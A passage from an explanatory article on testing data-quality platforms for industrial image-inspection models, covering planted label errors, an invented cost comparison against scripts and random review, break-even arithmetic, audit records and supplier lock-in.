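- a model that receives pictures with red and blue swapped

The test also needs pictures whose labels two inspectors have confirmed and models without a known weakness, because many tools list suspects even when nothing is wrong. If a platform flags 300 correct labels, checking them at 20 seconds each wastes 100 minutes. To test the search for slices, a company can randomly reassign a model's errors among the pictures so that they follow no real pattern.

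The platform has to compete with a simple script and with random review. The script might combine the open-source cleanlab package, a search for near-duplicates and a table of error rates for each condition. Suppose the 100 wrong labels are among 5,000 pictures, and reviewers spend three hours on each method's suggestions, enough for 540 pictures:

| Method | Hours of preparation | Hours of review | Wrong labels found | Found per hour |
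|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 0 | 3 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Script | 8 | 3 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Platform | 24 | 3 | 70 | 2.6 |

In this invented example, the platform finds the most errors but takes the most time per error. Its lead over the script could be due to chance. If it found 18 errors that the script missed, and missed 8 that the script found, the exact p-value is about 0.08. The hours need to include everyone's work, even that of the supplier's staff, because otherwise the results of a skilled consultant's week on the data could be attributed to the software.

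To test the search for slices, the plant's engineers describe in one sentence what they think is wrong with the model, and the team measures the error rate on new pictures that match the description. To test a repair, the team retrains the model separately with equal numbers of pictures chosen by the platform, by the script and at random, using the usual controls.

The test should include naturally occurring faults as well as planted ones, because AutoVDC's precision was much lower on the original KITTI labels than on planted errors. Inspectors should relabel a random sample of ordinary pictures from scratch to find these faults. The errors they find show how much each method misses under normal conditions.

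### Platform or in-house scripts

The strongest argument for a platform is that it saves time when the work is repeated. Suppose the first dataset takes 11 hours with a script and 27 with a platform, including review. Each later dataset needs three hours of review either way, plus four hours of preparation with the script or one with the platform. The platform is first ahead at the seventh dataset, with a total of 51 hours against 53. A plant that retrains one model a year may never reach seven datasets, while a carmaker that retrains 20 detectors a month reaches them within two weeks. If the licence fee is included, the platform needs more datasets to break even.

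A platform also applies the same checks to every version and stores the results, even after the engineer who set them up has left. This helps with audits. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for carmakers to trace data requirements to safety requirements, and Athena used LatticeFlow's automatic reports to document its model's performance for clients. But a report proves only that the checks ran, so an auditor still needs to know how many planted faults they would have caught. A language model's explanations can also vary between runs, so the record should include the images and error counts behind them.

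One argument for scripts is that the most useful parts of these platforms are fairly simple. One engineer who tried VibE said that searching the pictures by text was enough to check a hypothesis quickly, and a small program that uses CLIP can run such a search. The plant can also read its own script, change a threshold and keep confidential pictures on its own computers. But a script finds only the problems its author thought of, and a platform with a fixed set of checks has the same limit. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the script failed on most of the models with unfamiliar faults.

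Dependence on a supplier is another risk. Within nine months in 2026, Cleanlab changed owners and LatticeFlow launched two products for a different market. Inspection systems often run for many years, so a plant that buys a platform should insist on being able to export its labels, slice definitions and test results in a format other software can read. The plant can then rerun the most important checks with a script if the product is discontinued.
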